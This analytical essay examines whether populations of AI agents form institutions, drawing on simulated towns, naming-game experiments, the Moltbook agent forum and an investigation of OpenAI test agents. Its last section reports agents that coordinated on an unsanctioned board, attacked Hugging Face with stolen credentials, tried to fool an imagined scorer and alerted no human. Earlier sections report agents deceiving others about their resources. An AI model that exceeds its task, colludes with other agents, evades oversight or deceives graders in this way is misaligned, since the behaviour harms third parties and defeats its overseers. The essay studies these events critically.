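Press accounts give different figures. NDTV reported 183 crimes in the Grok town. heise's *Research simulation* put the mixed town's crimes at over 350, against the 237 in the paper. It also credited the GPT-5-mini agents with two laws, although the paper records no votes by them. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as the most stable and the highest in civic participation, but in absolute terms the mixed town's agents participated more. Some of these differences may come from different runs. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration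 several times and published one "representative" run of each. They noted that the numbers varied but the overall pattern didn't.

The researchers also assigned the summary labels themselves, and the labels don't always fit their definitions. They define "collapse" as having fewer than half of the starting agents operating before the 15 days are up. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet this definition, but the researchers labelled the first "dysfunction" and the second "complexity". The survival figures in the table are more reliable than the labels.

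### From a vote to a change in the world

When an agent submits a proposal, a language model called the Town Hall Administrator checks it for clarity and duplication. The Administrator is part of the host's software and is hidden from the residents. If the proposal passes, the Administrator carries it out by amending the constitution, registering a new tool, creating or removing an agent, or changing a setting of the simulation. Votes can also redistribute credits. New tools take longer because their author must supply working code and a second hidden model must review it.

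Unlike the laws in Rehm's fishery, a law in this town is a piece of text, and the host's language model decides how to implement it. Some laws give agents a new tool, and with it an ability they lacked, but a new constitutional article only adds text for them to read. Akkil and colleagues counted the articles but point out that the count doesn't show whether anyone complied with them.

Across the five towns, the agents added 59 articles but only two tools, which they used nine times in total. They also tried to add members but never succeeded.

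The attempt came from the few agents left in the mixed town. They proposed creating a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal "implemented". The survivors spent several days preparing. They passed a welcome protocol, and two of them published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would raise their number from three to four and improve their "Byzantine fault tolerance", a computing term for a group's ability to agree even if some members fail or lie. In the standard result, a group needs at least four members to tolerate one such failure.

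Lux never appeared, and the logs contain no use of the command that creates agents. Akkil and colleagues don't explain why, but the Administrator could mark a proposal as implemented without carrying it out, and seems to have done so here. The town did gain a tool named after Lux, so the Administrator may have thought the tool was all the proposal required. As a simple safeguard, the software could check the list of residents before marking such a law as implemented.

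The false record also made it harder to judge the agents' honesty. Akkil and colleagues list a claim about Lux among their verified cases of misinformation, because no such agent existed. But an agent that relied on the town hall's record would have had good reason to believe that Lux existed.

Agents also announced laws that had never passed. In the mixed town, Flora declared that Article 15 was active, although the voters had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal failed, an agent who had voted on it claimed that it had passed. If agents can confuse proposed, passed and executed laws, a town needs someone to settle a law's status. The host supplied a procedure for making laws, but its hidden staff consisted of the Administrator, a news reporter and two reviewers, with no judge or police officer.

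### What 98% approval means

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, and its approval rate for the whole run was 98%. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but they suggest that the town's 332 votes reflect active participation. The vote count is weak evidence of this, because the starting constitution made voting compulsory and treated silence as a breach of duty. Agents also had a need for "influence", which they could satisfy by getting a proposal accepted.

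The counting method may also have hidden some dissent. Proposals passed automatically at six votes, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closed at the sixth vote, up to three agents had no chance to object. The 98% is a share of the votes cast, so it would leave out those agents' views.

Some of the agreement was probably real, meaning the agents would have given the same answers separately. All ten were copies of one model, and many of their laws resembled ideas they had already been given. Flora's role description asked for an economy in which doing nothing was expensive, and one of the first laws was Flora's tax on inaction. Another law required public research claims to be testable, much as the starting constitution required proof of any claimed discovery. All the agents had read that constitution, so they had little reason to object. Still, copies of one model don't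 always agree, as the Gemini town's lower approval rate shows.

Conformity would mean that agents approved proposals because others did, or because approving was easiest. The experimenters had told every agent to weigh each proposal and not to vote for everything, so a tendency to approve would have had to overcome that instruction. A vote in favour may also have had few consequences when the law was only a statement of principle. In Rehm's fishery, where laws could take an agent's savings or expel it, the agents approved only about a quarter of valid proposals. One could test for conformity by having the Claude agents vote privately on planted proposals, some plainly harmful. Without such a test, 98% approval could reflect either agreement or conformity, and I would not read it as evidence of careful deliberation.

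The Claude town's record of no crimes covers only punches, thefts and arson, and leaves out deception, which was against the rules from the beginning. The researchers compared the agents' messages with the credit ledger and confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents begged for a credit, saying they had none left, while still holding some. This was more than in any other town, though the number overstates how often it happened, since one plea sent to five agents counts five times.

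### How the mix of models changes conduct

The mixed town had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules there with how often they did so among their own kind:

| Model | Share of actions that broke rules, single-model town | Share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
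| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

The researchers call this "normative drift", meaning that agents take on the norms of those around them. Grok's fall is large, but a simpler mechanism could explain much of it. In the all-Grok town, one punch led to another, so each agent had many more occasions to retaliate. The same agent among calmer neighbours would fight less even if its own standards had not changed.

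The Claude agents' three violations fit this explanation too. Kade committed all three after Flora, a Gemini agent in this town, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade had broken no rules in the all-Claude town, where nobody burned down its home. This is revenge against one offender, and it isn't clear that Kade had adopted a norm that permitted theft.

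Akkil and colleagues also describe the mixed town in two incompatible ways. They attribute the Grok agents' restraint to a "low-violation majority", but praise the Claude agents for behaving well among a "high-violation majority". Their figures support the first description, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations. The mixed town's three Grok agents also filled only three of the ten roles that Grok agents filled in their own town, so part of the change in their behavior could come from the roles.

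Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to predict a group's conduct from tests of each model alone. If agents retaliate, their behaviour depends on who else is present, whether or not they have norms in any deeper sense. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of its platform, argues that short tests miss such effects and offers the platform as a way to measure them. The company therefore benefits from striking differences between towns, although it has released its prompts and logs for others to check.

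### What records and reliable enforcement add

The agents in Emergence World had a constitution, a ledger and an archive throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of these records from that of everything else. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to doing so. Its agents live on a grid, search for food, can produce offspring, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also leave written notes, which later agents can read, revise or destroy. In one version of the world, agents can write notes, but no agent can see them afterwards.

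Without readable notes, groups had less collective memory, divided their labour less and split into more communities, about 17 per run. With readable notes, groups built up shared guides and plans, and about 41% of a community's members read a given note written there, compared with 6% of outsiders. This is roughly what North's account would predict, since records let agents rely on what others did before they met.

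However, populations without readable notes survived longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671. The researchers suggest this was because these agents had less information to process. Norms also appeared most often in this version, which the researchers interpret as a sign that agents had to keep re-establishing them. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how long each norm lasted. Each version had only five runs, and a language model identified the norms and other social patterns, so small differences between versions deserve little weight.

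One series of notes shows how a claim to authority can outlive the agent who made it. At step 2,603, an agent left a note ordering all agents to report to a certain square and threatening those who refused. Others soon wrote notes calling for independence, and at step 2,790 an agent wrote a new note threatening to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The dispute lasted 187 steps, longer than any agent could live. The notes preserved the commands, though agents may not have obeyed them.

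Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, studied institutions whose enforcement is automatic. These institutions are scripted players that collect fees, punish attacks on their members and redistribute wealth according to fixed rules. The twenty ordinary players are programs designed to imitate human play, not language models. Each round they can keep their tokens, give them to others or use them to attack, and they choose which institution to support, if any.

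Societies that could choose between two institutions grew richer than those with none and ended up less unequal. Poorer members in particular found more trading partners. The model shows what a rule can accomplish when adopting it is enough to put it into effect, but it doesn't test written records.

It gives another reason to be cautious about high approval. In one version, an institution attacked anyone who did not belong to it, and 87% of members chose to support it because staying outside was dangerous. Once nearly everyone had joined, it had few people left to attack, and the society prospered. The institution succeeded only if no strong rival already existed to defend its victims.

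## Shared norms and declared constitutions without enforcement

Most of the simulations so far came with a procedure for making rules or a script for enforcing them. But a group can also come to follow a rule that nobody proposed or voted on. For example, when a phone call drops, one person should ring back while the other waits. Either can ring, but if both do, both find the line engaged. Two people who are often cut off tend to repeat whatever worked last time, until each expects it of the other and it has become a norm.

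### How agents settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested whether language models do the same. In its "naming game", software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chooses a letter as a name, usually from a list of ten, without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Before choosing, each agent reads a record of its last five rounds. The software shuffles the list for each agent every time, so the agents can't coordinate by picking the first one.

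The group gets no reward for agreeing as a whole. The instructions describe only a long game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and don't mention a group.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and groups agreed on one name with each of the four models tested. With three of the models, groups agreed by about round 15, where a "round" is scaled to the size of the group. Groups running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, at a similar speed.

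The process is easiest to follow with only two names, Q and M. Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 chooses each name after a given history. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

Suppose that in round one, agent 1 picks Q and agent 2 picks M. They don't match, so each loses 50 points.

After a failure, an agent nearly always switches to the name its partner used. In round two, agent 1 therefore picks M (95.1% likely) and agent 2 picks Q (99.5%). Agent 1's new partner succeeded with Q and picks it again, while agent 2's new partner succeeded with M and picks it again. Both agents fail again and are now at −100.

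In round three, the histories of agents 1 and 2 are mirror images, so if the model treated the two letters alike, agent 1 would favour M exactly as strongly as agent 2 favoured Q. Instead, agent 1 chooses M with a probability of 54.9% and agent 2 with a probability of 84.8%. If they met again, they would agree on M about 47% of the time (0.549 × 0.848) and on Q about 7% (0.451 × 0.152). Agents repeat what succeeds, so each match on M makes M more common in later rounds. All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

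Researchers would not have predicted this result from testing single agents with no history. Ashery and colleagues also found lopsided outcomes with the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups, however, split 26 to 14, and 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

### How a committed minority overturns a norm

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one name and introduced agents that always used the other. These committed agents did not argue for their name, but the others kept failing to match them until some switched.

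| Model | Group size in this test | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about a quarter of the group. Here it ranged from zero for Llama 3.1, whose groups abandoned Q without outside pressure, to two thirds. The comparison between models is rough, since the Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds and that test had only three runs. All four models are also old. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a norm rests only on what agents have recently seen one another do, someone who can add enough stubborn agents can replace it. Adding them is difficult in a laboratory group of fixed size but much easier on a website where anyone can register as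 many agents as they like.

### An open forum for agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents write posts, comment and vote. Many of them run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. To register an agent, a person directs it to a file of instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains that the agent can then activate on a timer, by default at intervals of at least four hours, read the forum and decide whether to post. Its owner can also tell it what to post, down to the exact words.

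Each agent on Moltbook therefore depends on two hosts, the forum's operator and the agent's owner, who runs the agent and can disconnect it at any time.

Counts of these agents differ widely. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found 27,269 agents in an archive that ends on 5 February, up from 149 on 30 January. Both figures can be right, because the first counts registrations and the second counts agents that the archive recorded on the site. A short program could easily register many agents. Li reports that security researchers traced the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 agents per account.

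Longer studies find more active agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had written over 4 million posts. But active agents are not necessarily independent. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of the agents in their data had similar names, matching schedules or duplicate posts, which suggests that some owners were running several agents.

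The site's votes were even less reliable than its membership figures. The highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent they counted. They attribute such scores to agents reacting to triggers, but a flaw in the voting system is a simpler explanation. One agent described the flaw in a post that included code for sending 50 votes at once.

### The Claw Republic and the Church of Molt

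Zhang and colleagues divide the site's first days into three phases. On days one and two, agents mostly introduced themselves. On days three and four, they wrote more about governance and trade, and from day five these were the leading subjects. Zhang and colleagues call the middle phase "institution building", but they identified it by searching for keywords. A keyword search can show when agents began to write about governing, but not whether they had a working government or were joking about elections. Of the communities that agents created, 47.3% died within an hour.

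*Best Of Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the site's first days, describes a community called the Claw Republic, which a Claude agent opened and declared the "first government & society of molts". It published a manifesto, and later accounts say it also had a constitution. No citizen list, vote or enforced law has come to light, and its later history is unknown.

Other proposed governments have more detailed procedures. *Moltocracy*, a page in ClawHub's directory of OpenClaw add-ons, offers agents a "nation" with parties, a president and commands for listing laws and punishing citizens. Its example of a punishment is a seven-day warning. skills.sh's *MoltGov* describes a government whose founding account rules as "Founding Consul" until the first elections. Neither page shows that anyone used these procedures.

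Crustafarianism, also called the Church of Molt, left more of a record. The church announced in its first post, on 29 January, that it was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. According to ForkLog, the owner of the agent that founded it wrote on X that the agent had built the religion while he slept and that he woke to 43 prophets. The church has five tenets, beginning with "Memory is Sacred", and a scripture to which members add verses. Within nine days its forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. After about a month, the church claimed on its ClawHub page to have more than 850 members and 1,200 verses.

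An agent joins by running a script that registers it with the church's website. The script also writes to two files on the owner's computer, one for the agent's personality and one for its memory. This could in principle change how the agent behaves elsewhere, because it may read these files during other work. According to the joining page, agents should run the script only if their operators have explicitly asked them to, so under the church's own rules a person decides whether an agent converts.

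Meta bought Moltbook in March. By October, the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them verified as belonging to a person, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Exame sampled 24,538 posts from the site's whole history and sorted them by keyword. The share of posts mentioning Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% in the early phase to 0.7% between June and September, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. The ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of the early posts and 52% of the later ones. The change was sharpest from June, months after the sale, and Exame does not attribute it to Meta.

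Some of the busiest accounts posted about every three minutes, although the site's published limit for agents is one post every 30 minutes. These accounts may have had permission to exceed the limit, or the site may not have enforced it.

### How much people had prompted

Astral Codex Ten's follow-up post, *Moltbook*, searched for the instructions that owners had given their agents and found only four examples, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". An agent that founds a religion after such an instruction has still made some choices of its own, but it has made far fewer if its owner asked for a religion.

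Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.5. Li treats scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and those above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

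Nearly two thirds of the agents in Li's data posted too rarely to be classified. Of the 7,807 that posted enough, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-driven and 36.7% fell in between. These are shares of agents, so they don't measure what share of the posts people had prompted.

A security breach in early February allowed a partial check of Li's interpretation. The breach took the site offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, since agents whose owners were paying attention would return first. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, another sign of human involvement.

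Regular timing can show that a program is posting on a schedule, but not who chose the subject. An owner can set a timer and tell the agent to preach every time it wakes. Li's method would probably class the accounts that post every three minutes as autonomous, even if their owners told them what to post. It could also mistake an autonomous agent for a human-directed one, because an agent that sometimes wakes and decides not to post will leave uneven gaps.

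Li also traced six of the site's most famous themes, including the religion and the talk of consciousness, to the first account that posted about each. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. That may be true, but this test adds little support. If about a quarter of classifiable accounts look autonomous, a random sample of four would include none of them about 29% of the time.

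Crustafarianism's first post came from an account in the most irregular class. This doesn't refute the owner's story, because he could have prompted the agent often during the day and left it alone that night.

Li also claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, halving every 0.65 steps down a conversation. This figure comes from the declining length of the replies. Posts in human-prompted threads averaged 108 words and replies two levels down averaged 19, but the fall was almost identical in autonomous threads, from 113 to 22. The figure therefore seems to measure how much shorter replies are than posts, and is weak evidence of how quickly human influence fades.

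### Members, penalties and decisions

| | Who was a member | What a rule-breaker lost | What the group carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | The agents that the researchers enrolled | 50 points, and its partner lost 50 too | A shared choice of name, with no decision behind it |
| Claw Republic | Its founder, and nobody else on record | Nothing on record | Nothing on record beyond the founding texts |
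| Crustafarianism | Agents that ran the joining script | Nothing, as far as the church's pages show | Admissions, titles and a scripture |

The naming game produced the most uniform behaviour of the three, although it had no constitution. Its convention still does not meet Ostrom's test for a rule, which requires each participant to know that the others know the rule. Each agent had information about only one "Player 2", so it could predict its partner's choice but could not know that a group shared the practice. The agreed name is more like driving on the right, in Searle's example, than like a promise. Agents could not buy anything with their points, and none punished another for choosing the wrong letter.

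The Claw Republic declared a government, but no known conduct followed from it. In North's terms, it may not even have been an organisation, since an organisation requires more than a founder.

Crustafarianism comes closest to creating an institutional fact in Searle's sense. Early joiners counted as prophets, and once all 64 prophet seats were full, the church admitted newcomers only as "Devout Crustafarians". But the title of prophet carried little power, because newcomers could later write scripture too. The church's page on ClawHub describes the tenets as foundations that members "reflect upon", which makes them hard to break.

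None of the three bodies bound a person. Moltbook did affect people outside it. Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800% during the excitement. But the people who traded it were responding to a spectacle, and no rule made by agents required them to buy or sell.

### New social order or imitation

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents created a social order of their own or reproduced what they had read. Zhang and colleagues express both views. They write that agents spontaneously developed governance and religion within days, but also call the site's social life an illusion and leave open whether the agents shared any beliefs.

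Some of the evidence for a new order comes from large-scale patterns. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that, as in human communities, a small share of accounts and posts attracted most of the activity and attention, and interest in a post faded with time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as a society with no human users, but evidence that people prompted the agents makes this assumption hard to accept. The patterns could also arise with very little social life. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from replying to a new post in the feed. Programs that respond to whatever a feed shows them could concentrate attention on a few posts without forming any relationships.

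Detailed measures of interaction look much less human. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only 4.1% of the pairs of agents had replied to each other, no conversation went more than four levels deep, and about half of the comments were copies of templates. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) allows two interpretations of such findings. The agents may be superficially imitating a human forum, or social behaviour among agents may look unlike human conversation. The second possibility is worth keeping open, but it needs positive evidence, because otherwise any lack of contact could count as a new form of contact.

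The agents' behaviour may have been imitation. Astral Codex Ten argues that the models should be unusually good at writing like Reddit users on a site built like Reddit, because Reddit is a major source of their training text. OpenClaw also has a lobster theme, which gave thousands of agents the same material for a religion about claws and moulting. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the general behaviour in their training data.

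However, a copied rule can still govern a group. The housing cooperative's members owe the 50 euros even if the cooperative copied its bylaws word for word from a template. A constitution's resemblance to older texts explains where its words came from, but not whether anyone follows it.

Astral Codex Ten proposes a more useful test: looking for real causes and real effects. For example, if a religion on Moltbook forbids its members to use tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop using tools that day when working for their owners. One agent proposed a strike for 1 March, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours, and two others offered to join. The post argues that even a small strike would have been evidence that the organising was real.

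A controlled experiment could separate the explanations better than Moltbook's public record does. Researchers could give many agents identical instructions and let half of them read one another's posts, while the rest read unrelated text. If the isolated agents founded lobster churches just as often, contact would explain little. If only the connected agents adopted a rule, and different groups of them adopted different rules, the rules would more plausibly come from their interaction. The rules should also be arbitrary enough that they could not have appeared in the models' training data, and the researchers should check whether they affect the agents' work outside the forum.

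The naming game already meets part of this standard. Ashery and colleagues repeated it with random six-character strings, and the groups still agreed on one, so the agents cannot have copied the convention from an existing text. The result for M, which all 40 groups chose, is more ambiguous. The agents favoured M only after interacting, but if every group settles on the same convention, the model's own tendencies largely determine the outcome. Claude's groups split 26–14, which looks more like a convention that could have gone either way.

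After Moltbook's first weekend, Astral Codex Ten judged it "not too real yet". The post said agents were much better at founding things than at continuing them because they could work only so long without human guidance, and it expected this limit to ease as models improved. Models have improved since then, but by the summer the forum's own religion had nearly disappeared from Exame's sample. A lasting institution may require agents that can work longer on their own, but having such agents was not enough to sustain this religion.

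## How OpenAI's test agents organised themselves in July 2026

In a test in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity exercises. The agents could work unattended for days, and OpenAI meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found an unsanctioned way to communicate and used it as a shared message board. Over about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

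Nobody had given these agents a constitution or a voting procedure, so they either worked out how to organise themselves or relied on habits from training.

### How investigators reconstructed the events

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records what one agent did, including the reasoning it wrote before acting.

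Three people could not read all this in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. According to Mother Jones, one investigator half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI assistants tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have overstated how impressive the coordination was. The researchers also searched every transcript for team structures but had no time to study most of the results.

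OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions. Their agreed period ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says the agents kept breaking into its own systems after that.

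### A problem the agents had in common

Each ExploitGym task names a flaw in a program. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof of success. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the named flaw can't be used to obtain the flag. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had one of these tasks.

Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

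Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer they imagined. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. Their mistake also gave them a reason to cooperate, because a trick that fooled the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, whichever program it had to attack.

### Teams, coordinators and a successor

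Some agents found others with exactly the same task and formed what they called "exact task teams". Larger projects involved dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks.

The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and asked for help in its first message. About ten hours later, a newcomer with the same task introduced itself. Its computing budget for the run was much larger than the founder's. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The newcomer then divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Many recipients passed parts of their assignments on to other agents.

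This seems to have been looser than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. By the investigators' rough estimate, the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the attack on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to the successor.

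Most agents also seem to have joined the attack without being told to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. The attack resembled a volunteer project in which a few busy members hand out jobs and the rest mostly choose their own.

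### Agreed words for "wait", "go" and "stop"

Agents working on the same files could easily ruin one another's work, so they developed a small vocabulary to prevent this. HOLD told others to wait or leave something alone, GO approved an action, and VETO and STOP objected to one. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a file or project.

In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to write to it. The file disappeared, and the owner did not answer. Another member, which the investigators call D, had a backup but hesitated to restore it, writing in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled that a third agent had once waited before making an emergency repair, and decided to follow this precedent. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it was holding off on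 writing to the file.

The same conventions sometimes failed. One agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. Nobody answered in time, and it proceeded. Another agent issued a HOLD on some shared code, but somebody changed it anyway.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Anyone could post to the board under any name, so a leading coordinator announced that future GO messages would need a cryptographic signature. Under this method, an agent publishes a key that others can use to check that later messages come from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and together they signed 429 messages. A signature did not show that the sender had any right to give orders, and at least one agent acted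 on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own score

Some experiments helped the group but could ruin the task of the agent performing them. An agent might have to disable the program it was supposed to attack, or end its run early so that others could learn how scoring worked. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left.

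One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in such an experiment. "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," it reasoned. It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A still hesitated to waste its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did.

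The recruiters' argument was wrong. OpenAI had no check for improperly obtained flags, so a poisoned agent could still have passed, and one that gave up its task may have lost a good score. But the agents did not know this, and many believed they were giving up very little.

Agents could also refuse. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment on the scorer prepared to try it, but cancelled minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its own task was too high. Wijk and colleagues report no penalty for this. "Obey", the word KAM1196A used, therefore seems too strong. Agents gave in to arguments and to pressure to keep promises, but no known rule forced them to.

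### How often objections stopped anything

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it."

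The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials.

In the clearest case of an objection that worked, an agent with access to somebody else's email account considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board to approve or veto the plan. A second agent, which had itself found the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped it.

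Wijk and colleagues did not count how many vetoes other agents heeded, so nobody can say how often the system worked. They did find that no agent tried to warn a human, though between three and six considered it across all the transcripts. Some raised the alarm on the board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

The attack ended without a veto. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

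### Which tests of an institution the board met

| Test | What the board had |
|---|---|
| A record of past conduct (North) | Met: agents could read earlier messages and follow precedents |
| Rules that members know and use (Ostrom) | Partly met: agents used HOLD and VETO, but not all followed them |
| Penalties for breaking rules (North, Ostrom) | No known penalty beyond complaints |
| A way to tell which orders are valid (Hart) | Begun on the last day, with signatures |
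| Agreed ways to change rules and settle disputes (Hart) | None known: agents copied conventions they liked |
| Rules that last | A few days, with some sign of continuing |

The board was clearly an organisation in North's sense, with a division of labour and common projects. The case for calling it an institution is weaker and depends mainly on the HOLD and VETO conventions. No software applied these conventions, so they were not in-world rules like the laws in Rehm's fishery. Agents could break a HOLD whenever they liked, so those that complied had some reason other than software enforcement.

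D's behaviour comes close to Ostrom's later definition of working rules as those that participants cite to justify their actions. It weighed the ownership rule, its team's views and a precedent in its own reasoning, which was not addressed to its colleagues. Another agent noticed that many others were ignoring a HOLD and decided to keep to it anyway. Hart would look for such conduct as a sign of the internal point of view, since the agent could not have been copying the agents around it. Two examples don't establish how common this was, and a model's written reasoning may not show everything that influenced its action.

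Some agents also used the board's rules to decide what they were allowed to do. One found credentials for a cloud computing service. According to the investigators' paraphrase, it reasoned that it was free to explore them because the board had issued no HOLD. It gave more weight to the absence of a HOLD than to the limits of the task OpenAI had set.

The order had no procedure for making rules. Conventions spread by imitation, as they did in the naming game. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board received no messages in it. Hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. The signature policy was more deliberate, but one coordinator simply announced it.

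It is also hard to say whether this order could have lasted, because most of the agents were gone after four days. But a later group rediscovered the board after 13 July and began signing messages too, so at least one convention was still in use after many of its first users' runs had ended. That happened outside the agreed period, and the investigators did not study it.

### Useful coordination or a small society

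Some people see this as little more than useful teamwork. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, because collaboration between agents is an industry trend. His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to coordinate on a shared message board.

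The agents may also have learned to cooperate in training. OpenAI says it keeps its agents apart in most training and evaluation but sometimes lets them delegate work and message one another. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described training that has models work alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together. He said this was hard to achieve because earlier models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents distracted them. The newsletter concludes that the habits seen in July did not arise spontaneously.

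Events before the attack fit this explanation. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced an internal system that agents had been misusing, which erased the messages on an earlier board. By 8 July agents had created two new boards, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. The habit probably came from the models themselves, since it returned so soon after the messages were erased.

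One OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that multi-agent training could explain why agents accepted one another's requests as if they were instructions. The question was outside the investigators' remit, and nobody has shown that the training caused this behaviour. Researchers could test this by running the same tasks with two versions of a model, only one of which had been trained to work with others. The investigators could not have done so with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

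Others think the agents formed something closer to a society. David Rein, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, cited the agents' dialect, hierarchy and sacrifices, and said OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" in its systems, according to Mother Jones. Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was struck by the agents' "rational sacrifice" for the group.

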